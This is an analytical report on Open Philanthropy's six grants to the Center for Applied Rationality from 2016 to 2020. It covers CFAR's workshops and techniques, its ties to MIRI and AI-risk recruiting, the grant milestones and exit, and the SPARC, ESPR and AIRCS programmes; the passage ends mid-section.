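# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for Applied Rationality, 2016–2020

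## CFAR, its workshops and the six grants

Between 2016 and 2020, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended six grants totalling $3,614,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that taught reasoning and decision-making at residential workshops. Three of the grants supported CFAR as a whole, and the other three paid for summer programmes for mathematically gifted teenagers. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, got most of its money from another foundation, Good Ventures.

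In *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, its write-up of the first general grant, Open Philanthropy said its "primary interest" was that the workshops brought people into contact with effective altruism (EA) or strengthened their existing ties to it. Improving participants' reasoning mattered less to the foundation. EA is a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. The foundation hoped that some participants would then change their career plans, and work on the risks from advanced AI was among the careers it most wanted them to choose.

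### Origins at MIRI and LessWrong

CFAR grew out of two overlapping groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the community around LessWrong, a group blog about human rationality. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found both. MIRI was a Berkeley organisation that worked on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to help change that, according to a New York Times article quoted in Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. A week-long "minicamp" followed in May and June 2011, then a longer boot camp that summer and three more minicamps in 2012. The legal entity dates from July 2011, when it was called the Feynman Foundation. It became the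 Center for Applied Rationality in July 2012, two months after MIRI announced the new name in a progress report. People usually date CFAR's founding to 2012.

Salamon's co-founders included Michael "Valentine" Smith, Andrew Critch and Julia Galef, who was president until the end of 2016. Critch was also a research fellow at MIRI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016). In July 2015 CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a nearly three-week course for potential alignment researchers, and MIRI recruited from it.

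Funding also linked them. Salamon (2025), in *What’s going on at CFAR?*, writes that a large majority of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors worried about AI risk. She says they gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, other AI safety efforts, or because they believed it would help with AI risk in some other way. She gives no figures, but there is little reason to doubt her account, since she led CFAR for much of that time and the admission does little to help her fundraising appeal, which renounces this way of raising money.

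### A mainline workshop

CFAR's standard course, the mainline workshop, lasted about four and a half days and cost about $3,900. Over the years, roughly 1,900 guests attended a CFAR programme of at least that length. The workshops that CFAR resumed in 2025 have some 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers, according to Salamon, who says the format is the same as in 2015–2020. Groups may have been somewhat larger in those earlier years. According to the 2017 FAQ on CFAR's website, quoted by Rice and Naik, most workshops had around 32 participants and a few had up to 60.

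Participants drew up a "bugs list" of things they wanted to fix in their lives. These could be as small as a neglected exercise routine or as large as whether to quit a job. Classes were small, with much of the work done in pairs, and each introduced a technique or a way of looking at a problem. Participants then had long stretches of time to try the techniques on their own bugs, with help from staff and one another.

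*Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021), which CFAR compiled from its workshop handouts, lists thirteen core classes and thirteen short "flash" classes. Each core class has a confidence rating on a five-step scale from "preliminary/tentative" to "established and confirmed". The handbook describes a workshop more as a place to reflect, compare notes and try different approaches than as a course in a fixed set of methods. In a talk at an EA conference, *Center for Applied Rationality Workshop (2018)*, Duncan Sabien, then CFAR's curriculum director, called the techniques "all sort of fake", comparing them to single kicks and punches, which are drills and not a fight.

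The class named after the mathematician Richard Hamming came closest to what the funder wanted. Hamming was notorious at Bell Laboratories for asking colleagues what the most important problems in their fields were, and why they were not working on them. CFAR had participants ask themselves the "Hamming question". Salamon recalls that people at workshops became able, at least for a while, to reconsider things they had taken for granted, including career paths.

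After a workshop, participants could join an alumni mailing list and attend reunions. Staff also followed up with some participants to find out whether they were still using the techniques, and CFAR rewrote at least one class because of their answers.

### Three techniques

The rewritten class taught trigger-action plans, or TAPs. *Trigger-Action Planning*, a chapter of the handbook, gives four steps: choose a goal, find a trigger that will occur anyway, decide on an action to follow it, and rehearse the link between them, ideally ten times with eyes closed. Someone who wants more exercise might use the feel of the office's metal door handle as the trigger and looking at the stairwell as the action. Earlier versions of the class told people to take the stairs, but the follow-up showed that many had in effect learned to touch the handle, feel guilty and scold themselves in the elevator. Looking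 at the stairwell is a deliberately small action that takes almost no effort and gives the person a moment to choose.

The inner simulator is CFAR's name for the part of the mind that predicts what will happen without working it out in words. CFAR taught a technique called "Murphyjitsu" that uses it to find flaws in plans. Suppose someone plans to be at the airport by seven and thinks the plan is good. When they picture themselves still in a taxi at half past seven, they may notice that the scene doesn't surprise them, which means that some part of them expected it. They then ask what went wrong and use the first answer that comes to mind, such as an unpacked suitcase, to change the plan. They decide to pack the night before, picture the scene again, and keep revising the plan until being late would surprise them.

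Double crux is a method for working through disagreements. A crux is a belief that someone's opinion depends on, so they would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. Suppose two flatmates disagree about buying a car. One is in favour because she thinks their taxis cost more than a car would, and the other is against because she thinks they cost less. Each would switch sides if she turned out to be wrong about the cost, so they share a crux and can add up last month's receipts instead of arguing about cars. Sabien told his audience that CFAR's staff devised the method after asking why some arguments go so much better than others.

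TAPs have by far the best support from outside research of the three. They are CFAR's version of what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer named "implementation intentions". The chapter cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants, in which such plans beat the control condition by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. The average was 0.59 in the 34 studies about personal or health goals. Those are respectable effects for an intervention that takes so little effort. But the experiments weren't CFAR's, and they tested whether people carry out a goal they already have, not whether a workshop leads anyone to adopt a different goal, such as a new career.

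### From workshop to research

Lessons like the one about stairwells have little to do with AI risk, but CFAR's workshops were connected to it through the people who might go on to work in the field. Salamon estimated that when she joined in 2008, the work on existential risk from AI amounted to perhaps five full-time jobs spread over some twenty people. A few able recruits make a visible difference in a field that small. Funders use the term "talent pipeline" for the steps by which people learn of a field, train for it and take jobs in it, and CFAR's workshops looked like a plausible way into that pipeline.

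For the grants to pay off in research, several things had to be true, and in 2016 each of them was an assumption that still needed testing:

- The workshops attract people who could do useful work on AI risk and who were not already on their way to it. This is shakier than it sounds. A significant part of CFAR's workshop revenue, Salamon writes, came from people already in EA.
- The classes improve how participants reason, and the improvement survives the return home. Sabien warned his conference audience that hearing about push-ups is very different from doing them. Four and a half days of practice should do better than an hour's talk, but only a comparison with similar people who did not attend would show by how much.
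- Participants make contacts who tell them about problems, employers and openings, and they stay in touch.
- Some participants change career because of the workshop. Their own word on this is weak evidence, since nobody can observe the counterfactual, the career they would have had otherwise.
- The new career produces research that reduces the risk. That depends on the employer and on the state of the field, and it may take many years to judge.

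A workshop could serve the grants' purpose by improving participants' reasoning or by giving them new contacts, and either could happen without the other. Someone might learn nothing from the classes but meet a MIRI researcher over dinner and apply for a job there, while someone else might become a much better planner and stay in the same job. It would therefore be hard to judge the grants from evidence about the techniques, or the techniques from a list of career changes. Open Philanthropy put more weight on the contacts from the start, and by its 2018 renewal it intended to judge CFAR mainly on evidence of improved careers (Open Philanthropy, *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*, 2018).

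A few good researchers might have justified all of the grant money, if one thinks their work valuable enough, even if most participants never went into AI safety. But the workshops' effect is hard to judge from so few cases. The participants were hundreds of clever, ambitious people who chose to spend a week and a few thousand dollars on learning to think better, and some of them would have gone into AI safety anyway.

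### The change of focus in 2016

At first, CFAR officially favoured no particular cause. On 3 December 2016, Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that its aim was now explicitly AI safety. It would concentrate on AI and machine learning researchers, students in EA who wanted to direct their careers well, and "rationality geeks" interested in how thinking works.

She said that CFAR would spread thinking skills and not its own opinions about AI, because she saw making AI safe as a research problem on which nobody yet had opinions worth copying. She also argued that the quality of the field's collective thinking limited it more than the number of people who endorsed it did. Open Philanthropy had a somewhat different theory, and was paying chiefly for introductions and career changes. The two theories are compatible, but they would lead an evaluator to measure different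 things.

The announcement came about five months after the first general support grant, so it cannot have been a reason for that grant. Open Philanthropy was probably not very surprised by it, having already described CFAR in its write-up of the grant as particularly interested in the talent pipeline for AI risk. CFAR also continued its general workshops. Salamon told readers that CFAR still valued a varied rationality community and needed the revenue.

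Some supporters were unhappy, and one donor wrote in the comments on *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, which Salamon published nine days later, that they expected to stop giving. The donor argued that staff who spent their days with people committed to AI safety would be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that supported that commitment. The donor added that AI risk has no measure of progress comparable to temperature for global warming. Another commenter replied that people who know they share an aim can coordinate their plans in ways that an officially neutral group cannot. In the post, Salamon conceded that she had handled the matter badly with Galef and Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build an organisation with no favoured cause. At the end of the year Galef stepped down and Salamon became president.

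### The six grants

Two youth programmes are named in the grants. SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, took high school students in the United States. ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, took students aged 16 to 19 and began as a 2016 pilot called EuroSPARC. None of the six grants was specifically for the workshops for computer scientists that CFAR and MIRI ran together from 2018.

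The amounts below match Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to CFAR. Several of the months come from Good Ventures, which published parallel pages: *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* (2016), *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017), *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2018) and *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)* (2020).

| Date | Grant | Amount | Term | Purpose |
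| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 | Two years | Running costs, alumni events and half the pay of a logistics manager |
| July 2016 | General support | $1,035,000 | Two years | Workshops and organisational improvements, with $120,000 for EuroSPARC |
| May 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 | Two years | A two-week summer workshop for about 40 students |
| January 2018 | General support | $1,000,000 | Two years | Renewal of support for CFAR's work as a whole |
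| January 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 | Two years | Renewal, for SPARC and related activities |
| February 2020 | General support | $375,000 | About one year | "Exit grant" for operating costs |
| | Total | $3,614,000 | | |

The three general support grants add up to $2,410,000, slightly more than CFAR received for its own work, because $120,000 of the first grant went to EuroSPARC. If that sum is counted with the youth programmes, CFAR's own work received $2,290,000, or 63 per cent of the total, and the youth programmes received $1,324,000, or 37 per cent.

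In 2020, Open Philanthropy ended its general support for CFAR with an exit grant, a last grant that gives an organisation time to find other funders. It continued to fund SPARC through CFAR, and its list of grants shows a further $700,000 for that programme in 2022. That money is not part of the six grants or their total.

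## The general support grants of 2016, 2018 and 2020

Open Philanthropy recommended the first of its three general support grants to CFAR, for $1,035,000, in July 2016, although it wrote that CFAR's management and operations were "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees" and that it had seen only limited improvement in the previous two years. The write-up is long and quite frank, considering that CFAR's staff reviewed it before publication. The pages for the 2018 renewal and the 2020 exit grant have only a few sentences each, so the foundation's reasons for ending its support are much harder to find than its reasons for starting it.

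### The case for the first grant

Nick Beckstead led the investigation, which included several conversations with Salamon and some with the foundation's contacts in EA. The foundation concluded that CFAR broadly shared its values and goals. It also believed that CFAR had already had some success in attracting talented people to causes that EA favours, especially AI risk, and wanted CFAR to attract more of them.

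CFAR's poor management was part of the case for the grant. CFAR believed that more money would help fix its weaknesses, but a poor winter fundraiser in 2015 had left it with very small reserves. The foundation thought other donors were unlikely to pay for organisational improvements on this scale.

This argument is reasonable if a lack of money caused the bad management. An organisation without reserves can't hire an operations manager, and its senior people end up selling workshop places. But a badly managed organisation also tends to raise little money, in which case a large grant may let it carry on as before. The evidence in the write-up (a poor fundraiser, less funding than many other EA organisations had, and CFAR's own opinion) is consistent with either explanation.

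CFAR planned to spend the grant roughly as follows:

| Item | First year | Second year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisational improvements | $360,000 | $360,000 | $720,000 |
| Workshop scholarships | $100,000 | | $100,000 |
| EuroSPARC 2016 | $120,000 | | $120,000 |
| Half of a new staff post | $47,500 | $47,500 | $95,000 |
| Total | $627,500 | $407,500 | $1,035,000 |

Organisational improvements took up about 70 per cent of the money. CFAR planned to raise salaries and introduce a variable pay scale, hire an executive assistant and someone for operations, outsource its accounting, and relieve senior staff of some sales work. The foundation was interested in participants' careers, and trusted that a better-run CFAR would change more of them. The scholarships would have paid for about 25 places at the usual price of $3,900.

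Open Philanthropy's other main reservation was that CFAR might mainly attract people with no experience in AI or machine learning. It wanted more people with that experience to work on AI risk, and it was "highly uncertain" how valuable it would be to attract people without it.

### Three success stories

Open Philanthropy gave three cases in which it thought CFAR had plausibly made a difference. The most important, if true, was the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology and that Open Philanthropy had funded in 2015 and 2016. Conversations with CFAR and comments by the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, suggested that CFAR's workshops had played a significant role. Tegmark's comments are stronger evidence than CFAR's, since he had no obvious need to share the credit. Still, the institute might have been founded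 without the workshops, even if they mattered a good deal to its founders.

The 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) has the clearest link between cause and effect, because MIRI hired some of the participants. But people who spend almost three weeks at a MIRI programme are presumably already interested in MIRI, and some might have applied for a job there without attending.

The value of the recruits was a bigger problem. When the foundation decided on the grant, it found this value difficult to judge and guessed that it might be high. By the time it published the write-up, it had completed an evaluation of MIRI and now had "a substantially lower estimate of the value of this activity", though it was still quite unsure. This greatly weakened its best-supported example. MSFP still counted in CFAR's favour as the one possible exception to the foundation's complaint about CFAR's slow improvement,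 because running a programme well is a sign of competence whatever MIRI's research is worth.

The programme also had a drawback that the write-up omits. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a question-and-answer thread with CFAR's staff on LessWrong, Salamon wrote that MSFP had produced research staff but that most of CFAR's "least stable people" had also come out of it. She had come to think that spending weeks on end in a workshop was bad for people.

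Wave, a startup that reduces the fees on money that migrants send home, is the weakest of the three. Its founder described CFAR as influential in the company's success, but that is one person's opinion. It also concerns how well someone did a job, while the foundation mostly wanted people to choose different jobs.

All three cases are successes chosen from several years of programmes, so they are little evidence of how often such successes happened. The foundation claimed only that it was "plausible" that the workshops were effective at this kind of recruitment, and the cases support about that much.

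### Milestones and follow-up questions

By the end of the first year, the foundation hoped to see a much more effective organisation, and alumni in highly impactful work who gave CFAR some of the credit. In deciding whether to renew, it planned to check CFAR against milestones that CFAR had set for itself. They included:

- publishing metrics of its impact, especially on significant changes of plan by its alumni
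- improving its accounting and financial reports
- sending quarterly updates to supporters and quarterly financial reports to its board, and putting annual reviews and plans on its website
- improving its fundraising, for example with a better donor database, closer relationships with top donors and open house events

If CFAR improved in these ways, the foundation would probably renew the grant and would consider helping CFAR grow. It might also renew the grant if CFAR achieved something else unexpected.

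Only the first of these milestones concerned CFAR's effect on people, and it required CFAR to publish figures but set no minimum for them. CFAR could therefore have met all four while changing very few careers.

The foundation's own follow-up questions were closer to what it cared about. It wanted to know whether CFAR had documented the changes of plan it could fairly claim credit for, how many there were, and which mattered most. It asked whether MSFP and similar efforts had led to new hires at MIRI, and whether other groups working on AI risk could name staff or donors whom CFAR had influenced. It also asked about EuroSPARC, how impressive the scholarship holders were, and how likely they would have been to attend without the money. Only the last question was explicitly about a counterfactual, and it concerned attendance rather than careers.

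### The 2018 renewal

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2018 with $1,000,000 over two years, slightly more than the $915,000 the first grant had provided for CFAR's own work. Beckstead was again the investigator. Open Philanthropy reported in a single sentence that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement". It did not say which milestones CFAR had missed, and the grant page has no answers to the follow-up questions from 2016.

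Salamon's later account gives the verdict some support. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, she credited Pete Michaud (executive director for a few years), Sabien and others with making CFAR "into more of a functioning institution". She said she had taken a less active role while they did it, because she might have meddled. She thought Sabien had done much to turn CFAR from "spaghetti code" that nobody could hand over into an organisation that could take on and train new staff. She wrote this during a fundraiser, which is a reason for caution, but she also said that she had not been very easy to work with, so the improvement was probably real.

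It is less clear how secure it was. Sabien left in October 2018, and Michaud had left by the end of 2019. Salamon thought accountability had improved further since then, but added that she would not fully trust her own judgement on this. Staff had stayed for a median of 2.2 years, and seven (32 per cent) had left within their first year. The CFAR employee who gave these figures compared the median with 4.2 years for American workers. A commenter pointed out that the American figure measures how long people have been in their current jobs so far, so the true gap is wider.

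With the renewal, the foundation would now judge CFAR primarily on whether it provided "adequate evidence of its programs resulting in improved career trajectories". This test was much closer to the purpose of the grants than a donor database. But the foundation did not define "adequate", set a target number of careers or ask for a comparison group. CFAR also had to provide the evidence itself, so it could fail either because its programmes were not changing careers or because it could not document the changes.

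CFAR does not seem to have been well equipped to produce the documentation. According to the 2019 thread, one employee was responsible for measuring impact and reporting on it, and he also spent about 16 weeks of that year helping to run workshops. CFAR was looking for someone to join him. According to another answer, CFAR tracked less data than it wanted to.

The test also did not fully match what CFAR's staff thought they were doing. One of them wrote that the workshops for computer scientists did cause the kind of career changes that EA organisations count, but that this was a poor way to see their main purpose, which was to help people become more oriented and capable in thinking about AI risk. Staff are less likely to collect good data on a measure they care little about, even if their programme does well on it.

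### The decision to stop

In an overview of its finances with figures up to 1 December 2019, CFAR wrote that Open Philanthropy had "decided not to continue providing us general support at this time" but was recommending a "partial exit grant" of $375,000. Open Philanthropy awarded the grant in February 2020, saying the money would provide about a year of operating support. It repeated its 2018 description of CFAR and of its own interest in the workshops, but gave no reason for ending its support.

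CFAR did not explain the exit in its overview either, and the question-and-answer thread, which opened on 20 December 2019, has no explanation. Open Philanthropy had sometimes explained its exits. Beckstead had investigated an earlier exit grant to a group that wanted to improve how scientific research works. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Research* (2017) says that the foundation had given the field less attention than it expected and did not feel able to evaluate the group's work properly. But EA funders commonly gave no explanation. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), a grantmaker wrote that EA funders tended to give little feedback to the organisations they funded or turned down, usually for lack of time.

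The foundation's reason for not renewing the grant can only be inferred. It probably did not find CFAR's evidence about careers good enough, since it had said it would judge the 2018 grant primarily on that evidence and the grant's two years were nearly over. But it could also have accepted the evidence and found better uses for the money.

Changes inside the foundation may have played a part. In the foundation's annual review, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Holden Karnofsky (2019) listed CFAR among its major EA grants and did not criticize it. He also said that the foundation was trying a new approach to setting grant sizes for some of its largest EA grantees, but not whether CFAR was among them. He reported that Beckstead was now leading a project to examine the debatable views behind the foundation's priorities. Claire Zabel investigated the exit grant in Beckstead's place.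 A new investigator may well read the same record differently, though there is no evidence that this happened here.

A general loss of trust in CFAR fits the facts less well, because the foundation kept funding SPARC through it. The objection seems to have been to the adult programmes or to the value of supporting CFAR as a whole.

### What the money meant to CFAR

CFAR said it received about $500,000 a year in general support from Open Philanthropy from 2016 to 2019, which agrees with the first two grants spread over four years. CFAR's totals leave out SPARC, ESPR and LessWrong, which were legally part of it but had separate funding and management.

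In 2018 CFAR received about $2.2 million. Half came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on risks to humanity's survival, and $800,000 of that half was for the down payment on a permanent venue in Bodega Bay, California. CFAR spent about $2.6 million that year, about 40 per cent of it on buying and renovating the venue and about a quarter on salaries. Excluding the $800,000, its income was about $1.4 million, and half a million dollars from Open Philanthropy would have been more than a third of that.

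The proportion was similar in 2019, when CFAR had received about $1.5 million by the start of December. Grants made up 84 per cent of this and workshop revenue 16 per cent, or about $240,000. CFAR would have had to roughly triple its workshop revenue to replace the foundation's support, and raise it further to cover the cost of the extra workshops.

CFAR expected to spend about $115,000 a month in 2020. The exit grant would cover a little over three months at that rate, so the "year of operating support" can only have meant a year's contribution to CFAR's costs, at three-quarters of the usual level. CFAR had $650,000 in cash and expected $575,000 in grants and about $215,000 from MIRI for programmes they had run together. It estimated that this money would last about 12 months, less than the 18 it preferred. The expected grants probably included the exit grant, without which the money would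 have lasted about nine months.

Losing a funder was serious for CFAR but not an immediate crisis. It planned to apply for $225,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and said it needed new sources of money to avoid major cutbacks. At some point afterwards, apparently in 2020, Adam Scholl of CFAR's staff described the organisation as "on sabbatical". The loss of funding may not explain this, since Scholl wrote that CFAR had planned to set aside a couple of months that year anyway, and its staff had mentioned such plans in the December thread.

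### A funder that continued

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from people in EA, supported CFAR in the same years with smaller sums. Its first grant in this period was $174,021 in August 2018. Beckstead, who made the fund's decisions, announced the grant in *July 2018* (2018), seven months after the Open Philanthropy renewal that he had also investigated, so it was not an independent endorsement. The grant was also not much of a judgement on CFAR's programmes, because according to a summary of *July 2018*, the grants in that round were meant to save staff time at five organisations and were sized roughly by each one's number of staff.

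The fund's 2019 grants are a better comparison because by then a group made the decisions through independent voting and discussion, as the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains. CFAR received $150,000 that spring, with no conditions. The fund member behind the grant had significant concerns, but thought CFAR's total impact had been very large and easily worth its cost, and that whatever had produced this impact was still working. Oliver Habryka, who posted the fund's reasons online, was unsure how far Salamon was still involved in running CFAR, even after talking to her. She later said that she had not been certain herself in April.

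The fund also considered making its money conditional on changes at CFAR, but decided against it. Changes that look easy from outside are often hard for good reasons, and conditions give a grantee an incentive to do the minimum and be less open about the rest. This is a fair criticism of milestones like those of 2016, most of which CFAR could meet by producing reports. It applies less to the 2018 test, which was about results, although a grantee that must prove its results also has a reason to present them favourably.

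After the spring grant, the fund member planned to talk to most of CFAR's staff, then either propose changes and make further funding depend on them, stop funding CFAR, or accept its plans. The fund was evidently satisfied, because later that year it recommended another $150,000, with the stated purpose of helping promising people reason better and find high-impact work, such as reducing existential risk. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists this grant among the recommendations the fund did not pay, and CFAR reported that an anonymous donor provided the money instead.

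Open Philanthropy wanted nearly the same thing from CFAR, yet within months it decided to stop funding it. The size of the grants partly explains why the two funders decided differently, since $150,000 is easier to risk than half a million a year. But they had also asked for different kinds of evidence. The fund was willing to rely on CFAR's past successes as long as it saw no sign that whatever had produced them was gone, while Open Philanthropy had asked CFAR to show that its current programmes were changing careers.

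## The programmes for school students and computer scientists

In 2018, Open Philanthropy asked CFAR for evidence about careers. It never publicly asked for similar evidence about the youth programmes, and it kept funding them for years after ending its general support for CFAR. The workshops for computer scientists produced career changes that CFAR could count within two years, but Open Philanthropy supported those workshops only indirectly.

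### SPARC

SPARC lasts two weeks, and many of its students have done very well in national or international mathematics competitions. By 2016 it had existed for three years without full-time staff. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, managed it. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in AI at Stanford, looked for corporate sponsors. Of the five people mainly responsible for the programme, only Salamon was paid for it, and Open Philanthropy understood that she spent little more time on it than the volunteers did.

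SPARC cost only about $90,000 in 2015 because so much of the labour was free. The 2016 grant provided $137,000 for the first year, about 50% more than the 2015 budget, and $167,000 for the second. SPARC also expected about $30,000 a year from the Future of Life Institute. That money was for a programme that emphasised AI, correcting cognitive biases and choosing a high-impact career, with AI safety research as a leading option.

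Much of the new money was for a logistics manager, whose pay SPARC and CFAR were to share equally. Two months later, the first general support grant covered CFAR's half, so Open Philanthropy was paying for the whole post. By then CFAR expected the manager to spend only half their time on SPARC and the rest on CFAR's own operations.

The grant also paid for alumni events, travel and unexpected costs. SPARC had no reserves, and the grant let it save the money it raised from companies, which it estimated at a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. Steinhardt had told the foundation that without the grant he would have to spend more time on fundraising and might not raise enough.

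The foundation thought very highly of several instructors and had heard good things about SPARC from its contacts. It could see from the students' backgrounds that they were unusually talented, and it hoped that some of them would become interested in EA and in the risks from advanced AI. But it admitted that the programme's impact was hard to assess, since SPARC was new and its students were still in high school. Its main reservation was that CFAR would supervise the logistics manager, because it had doubts about CFAR's management.

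The foundation also wanted the grant to free up time for several of the people handling SPARC's logistics, because it believed they did important work elsewhere. If the grant saved Christiano and Steinhardt a few weeks a year for research, it could have been worth making even if no student ever changed their plans.

The foundation's follow-up questions covered who got the logistics job, whether CFAR managed that person well, how much time the instructors had saved, what else SPARC had been able to do as a result, and how the corporate fundraising had gone, but not what became of the students. When Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2018 for nearly twice the original sum, it repeated its hopes for the students and referred readers to the 2016 write-up for its reasons.

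### From EuroSPARC to ESPR

The European pilot, EuroSPARC, ran for eight days in the summer of 2016. The $120,000 grant was for about 20 students and 10 instructors, or roughly $6,000 per student, although CFAR kept part of it for unexpected costs and general support. Students paid nothing, and those who needed it could get help with travel. Unlike SPARC, the pilot paid its instructors, including for preparation.

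Open Philanthropy understood that EuroSPARC would probably not have gone ahead that year without the grant. For most of the money it gave CFAR, it is much harder to say what would have happened otherwise. The foundation planned to judge the programme itself by whether it attracted good students, whether they enjoyed it and whether SPARC's instructors thought it had gone well. None of these criteria measured whether the programme affected what students did later.

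The 2017 grant for ESPR, the pilot's successor, works out at about $4,250 per student, with about 40 students a year. Open Philanthropy expected the programme to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact", according to *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*.

In 2019 CFAR turned ESPR into an independent organisation under Jan Kulveit, who had helped to start the Czech rationality and EA community and had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford. CFAR (2019) reported that December that it had sent one person to help with the handover and that, as far as it could tell, the programme had gone "splendidly". Open Philanthropy then gave ESPR $510,000 over two years, 50% more than the 2017 grant. Claire Zabel investigated both this grant and CFAR's exit grant. Open Philanthropy was therefore increasing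 its support for this kind of teaching at about the time it withdrew from CFAR, which makes it less likely that it had lost faith in rationality training in general.

The grants then grew much larger. In May 2022 ESPR received $4,715,000, partly for an alumni residency in London (Good Ventures' *European Summer Program on Rationality — General Support (2022)* (2022)). That is about $1.1 million more than all six CFAR grants together. When the foundation renewed SPARC's funding that August, it hoped that students would pursue ideas related to EA and to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority (Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022)). SPARC's next grant, of $180,000, was also an exit grant (Open Philanthropy's *SPARC General Support*). The foundation therefore stopped funding SPARC too, years after it had ended general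 support for CFAR.

### What is known about the students

Neither the foundation nor the programmes seem to have published figures on what the students went on to do. ESPR's description of itself, quoted in the EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality*, mentions International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists, web entrepreneurs and student researchers among its past participants. This is good evidence that ESPR attracts able students but hardly any evidence of how it affects them, since the medallists were presumably already good at mathematics when they arrived.

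A survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020 offers some indirect support for reaching people at this age. It covered about 200 people, most of whom worked on the long-term future or were interested in doing so. Eli Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that, on average, they first heard of EA or related ideas at 20 but thought 16 would have been the best age. Many wished they had known about EA before university because it would have affected what they studied. Only five said they would have preferred to hear about it later.

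Rose, who worked on the foundation's grants in this area, knew that people might misremember how receptive they had been as teenagers, but still thought the answers were a meaningful point in favour of high school outreach (Open Philanthropy). They are weaker evidence than that suggests, because the foundation had mostly invited people whose careers it already considered promising, so the survey largely missed anyone who heard about EA at 16 and lost interest or disliked it. The survey also came too late to influence any of the six grants, although it may have encouraged the much larger 2022 grant to ESPR.

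### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

In September 2016, CFAR tried out a workshop for people in machine learning. With a grant from the Future of Life Institute, it ran most of a standard workshop for 23 participants and added a day of discussion about AI alignment. In February 2018, CFAR and MIRI started a more ambitious programme, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which MIRI also helped to run. Groups were usually smaller, at around 15, and alignment took up about half of the curriculum.

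The workshops lasted about four days, and many took place at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay. They were free, and the organisers paid for travel from anywhere in the world. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, a typical day consisted of talks, classes, discussions and walks, and the evenings often included games or a night hike. Participants heard about thinking tools similar to CFAR's, forecasting, possible research directions and different people's ideas of where the technical problems lie, including approaches from outside MIRI, such as Christiano's.

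CFAR estimated that it had spent about a third of its staff time on AIRCS since 2018. AIRCS and MSFP, MIRI's summer programme, together made up about half of CFAR's workshop output in 2018 and 2019.

Most AIRCS participants were programmers, and the rest included mathematicians and physicists, which partly addressed the foundation's concern about participants with no experience in AI or machine learning. But MIRI drew many of them from the functional programming community, whose members build programs out of mathematical functions. This suited MIRI, which did much of its work in Haskell, a functional language. A good Haskell programmer may know very little about machine learning, so the workshops probably served MIRI's hiring needs better than the need the foundation had described.

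### How the foundation's money reached AIRCS

Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to CFAR, *Center for Applied Rationality*, includes no grant for AIRCS. The foundation's money could reach the workshops through its general support for CFAR, which helped to pay the staff who ran them, and through MIRI, which reimbursed CFAR for some of the costs. Most of what MIRI owed CFAR at the end of 2019 may have been for AIRCS, but CFAR gave only a combined figure for AIRCS and MSFP.

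MIRI was already well funded by the foundation when the workshops began. The foundation had given it only $500,000 in 2016 because it was unconvinced by MIRI's approach to research, but Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a grant of $3,750,000 over three years. In 2018, MIRI raised about $5.1 million, of which $1.4 million came from the foundation, including $150,000 for a separate programme to retrain people for alignment work.

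MIRI might have run the AIRCS workshops in 2018 without Open Philanthropy's grant, though perhaps not as many of them. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), donors had given far more than expected in 2017, partly because of high cryptocurrency prices, and MIRI used the surplus to recruit more widely. AIRCS was one of the main things the surplus paid for.

The clearest link is a grant to MIRI of $2,652,500 over two years, which the foundation first recommended in February 2019 and increased that November. Open Philanthropy listed "computer scientist workshops" among the activities MIRI planned to spend it on, along with research, a summer fellows programme and internships, but did not say how much each would receive. A committee on EA grants set the total by combining its members' judgements, so the amount does not show how the committee rated AIRCS.

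In February 2020, the month of CFAR's exit grant, the foundation recommended a much larger grant to MIRI, which hired the researchers CFAR helped to recruit. The grant was again for general support. Open Philanthropy gives the amount as $7,703,750, while Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) gives $6,243,750, perhaps because another donor paid the difference. Neither description of the grant mentions the workshops, and little of the money can have gone to them, because the last ones took place early in 2020, before the pandemic. MIRI had planned ten for that year, and by 2023 it had no plans for more.

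### A workshop that was also a job interview

In 2018 MIRI described the workshops as invitation-only events "targeted at potential future hires" with strong engineering backgrounds, and said they were very useful for getting to know them (MIRI (2018)), so some participants were also job applicants. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to an account by one of these applicants, the logician Arthur Milchior, who had applied to MIRI in 2019.

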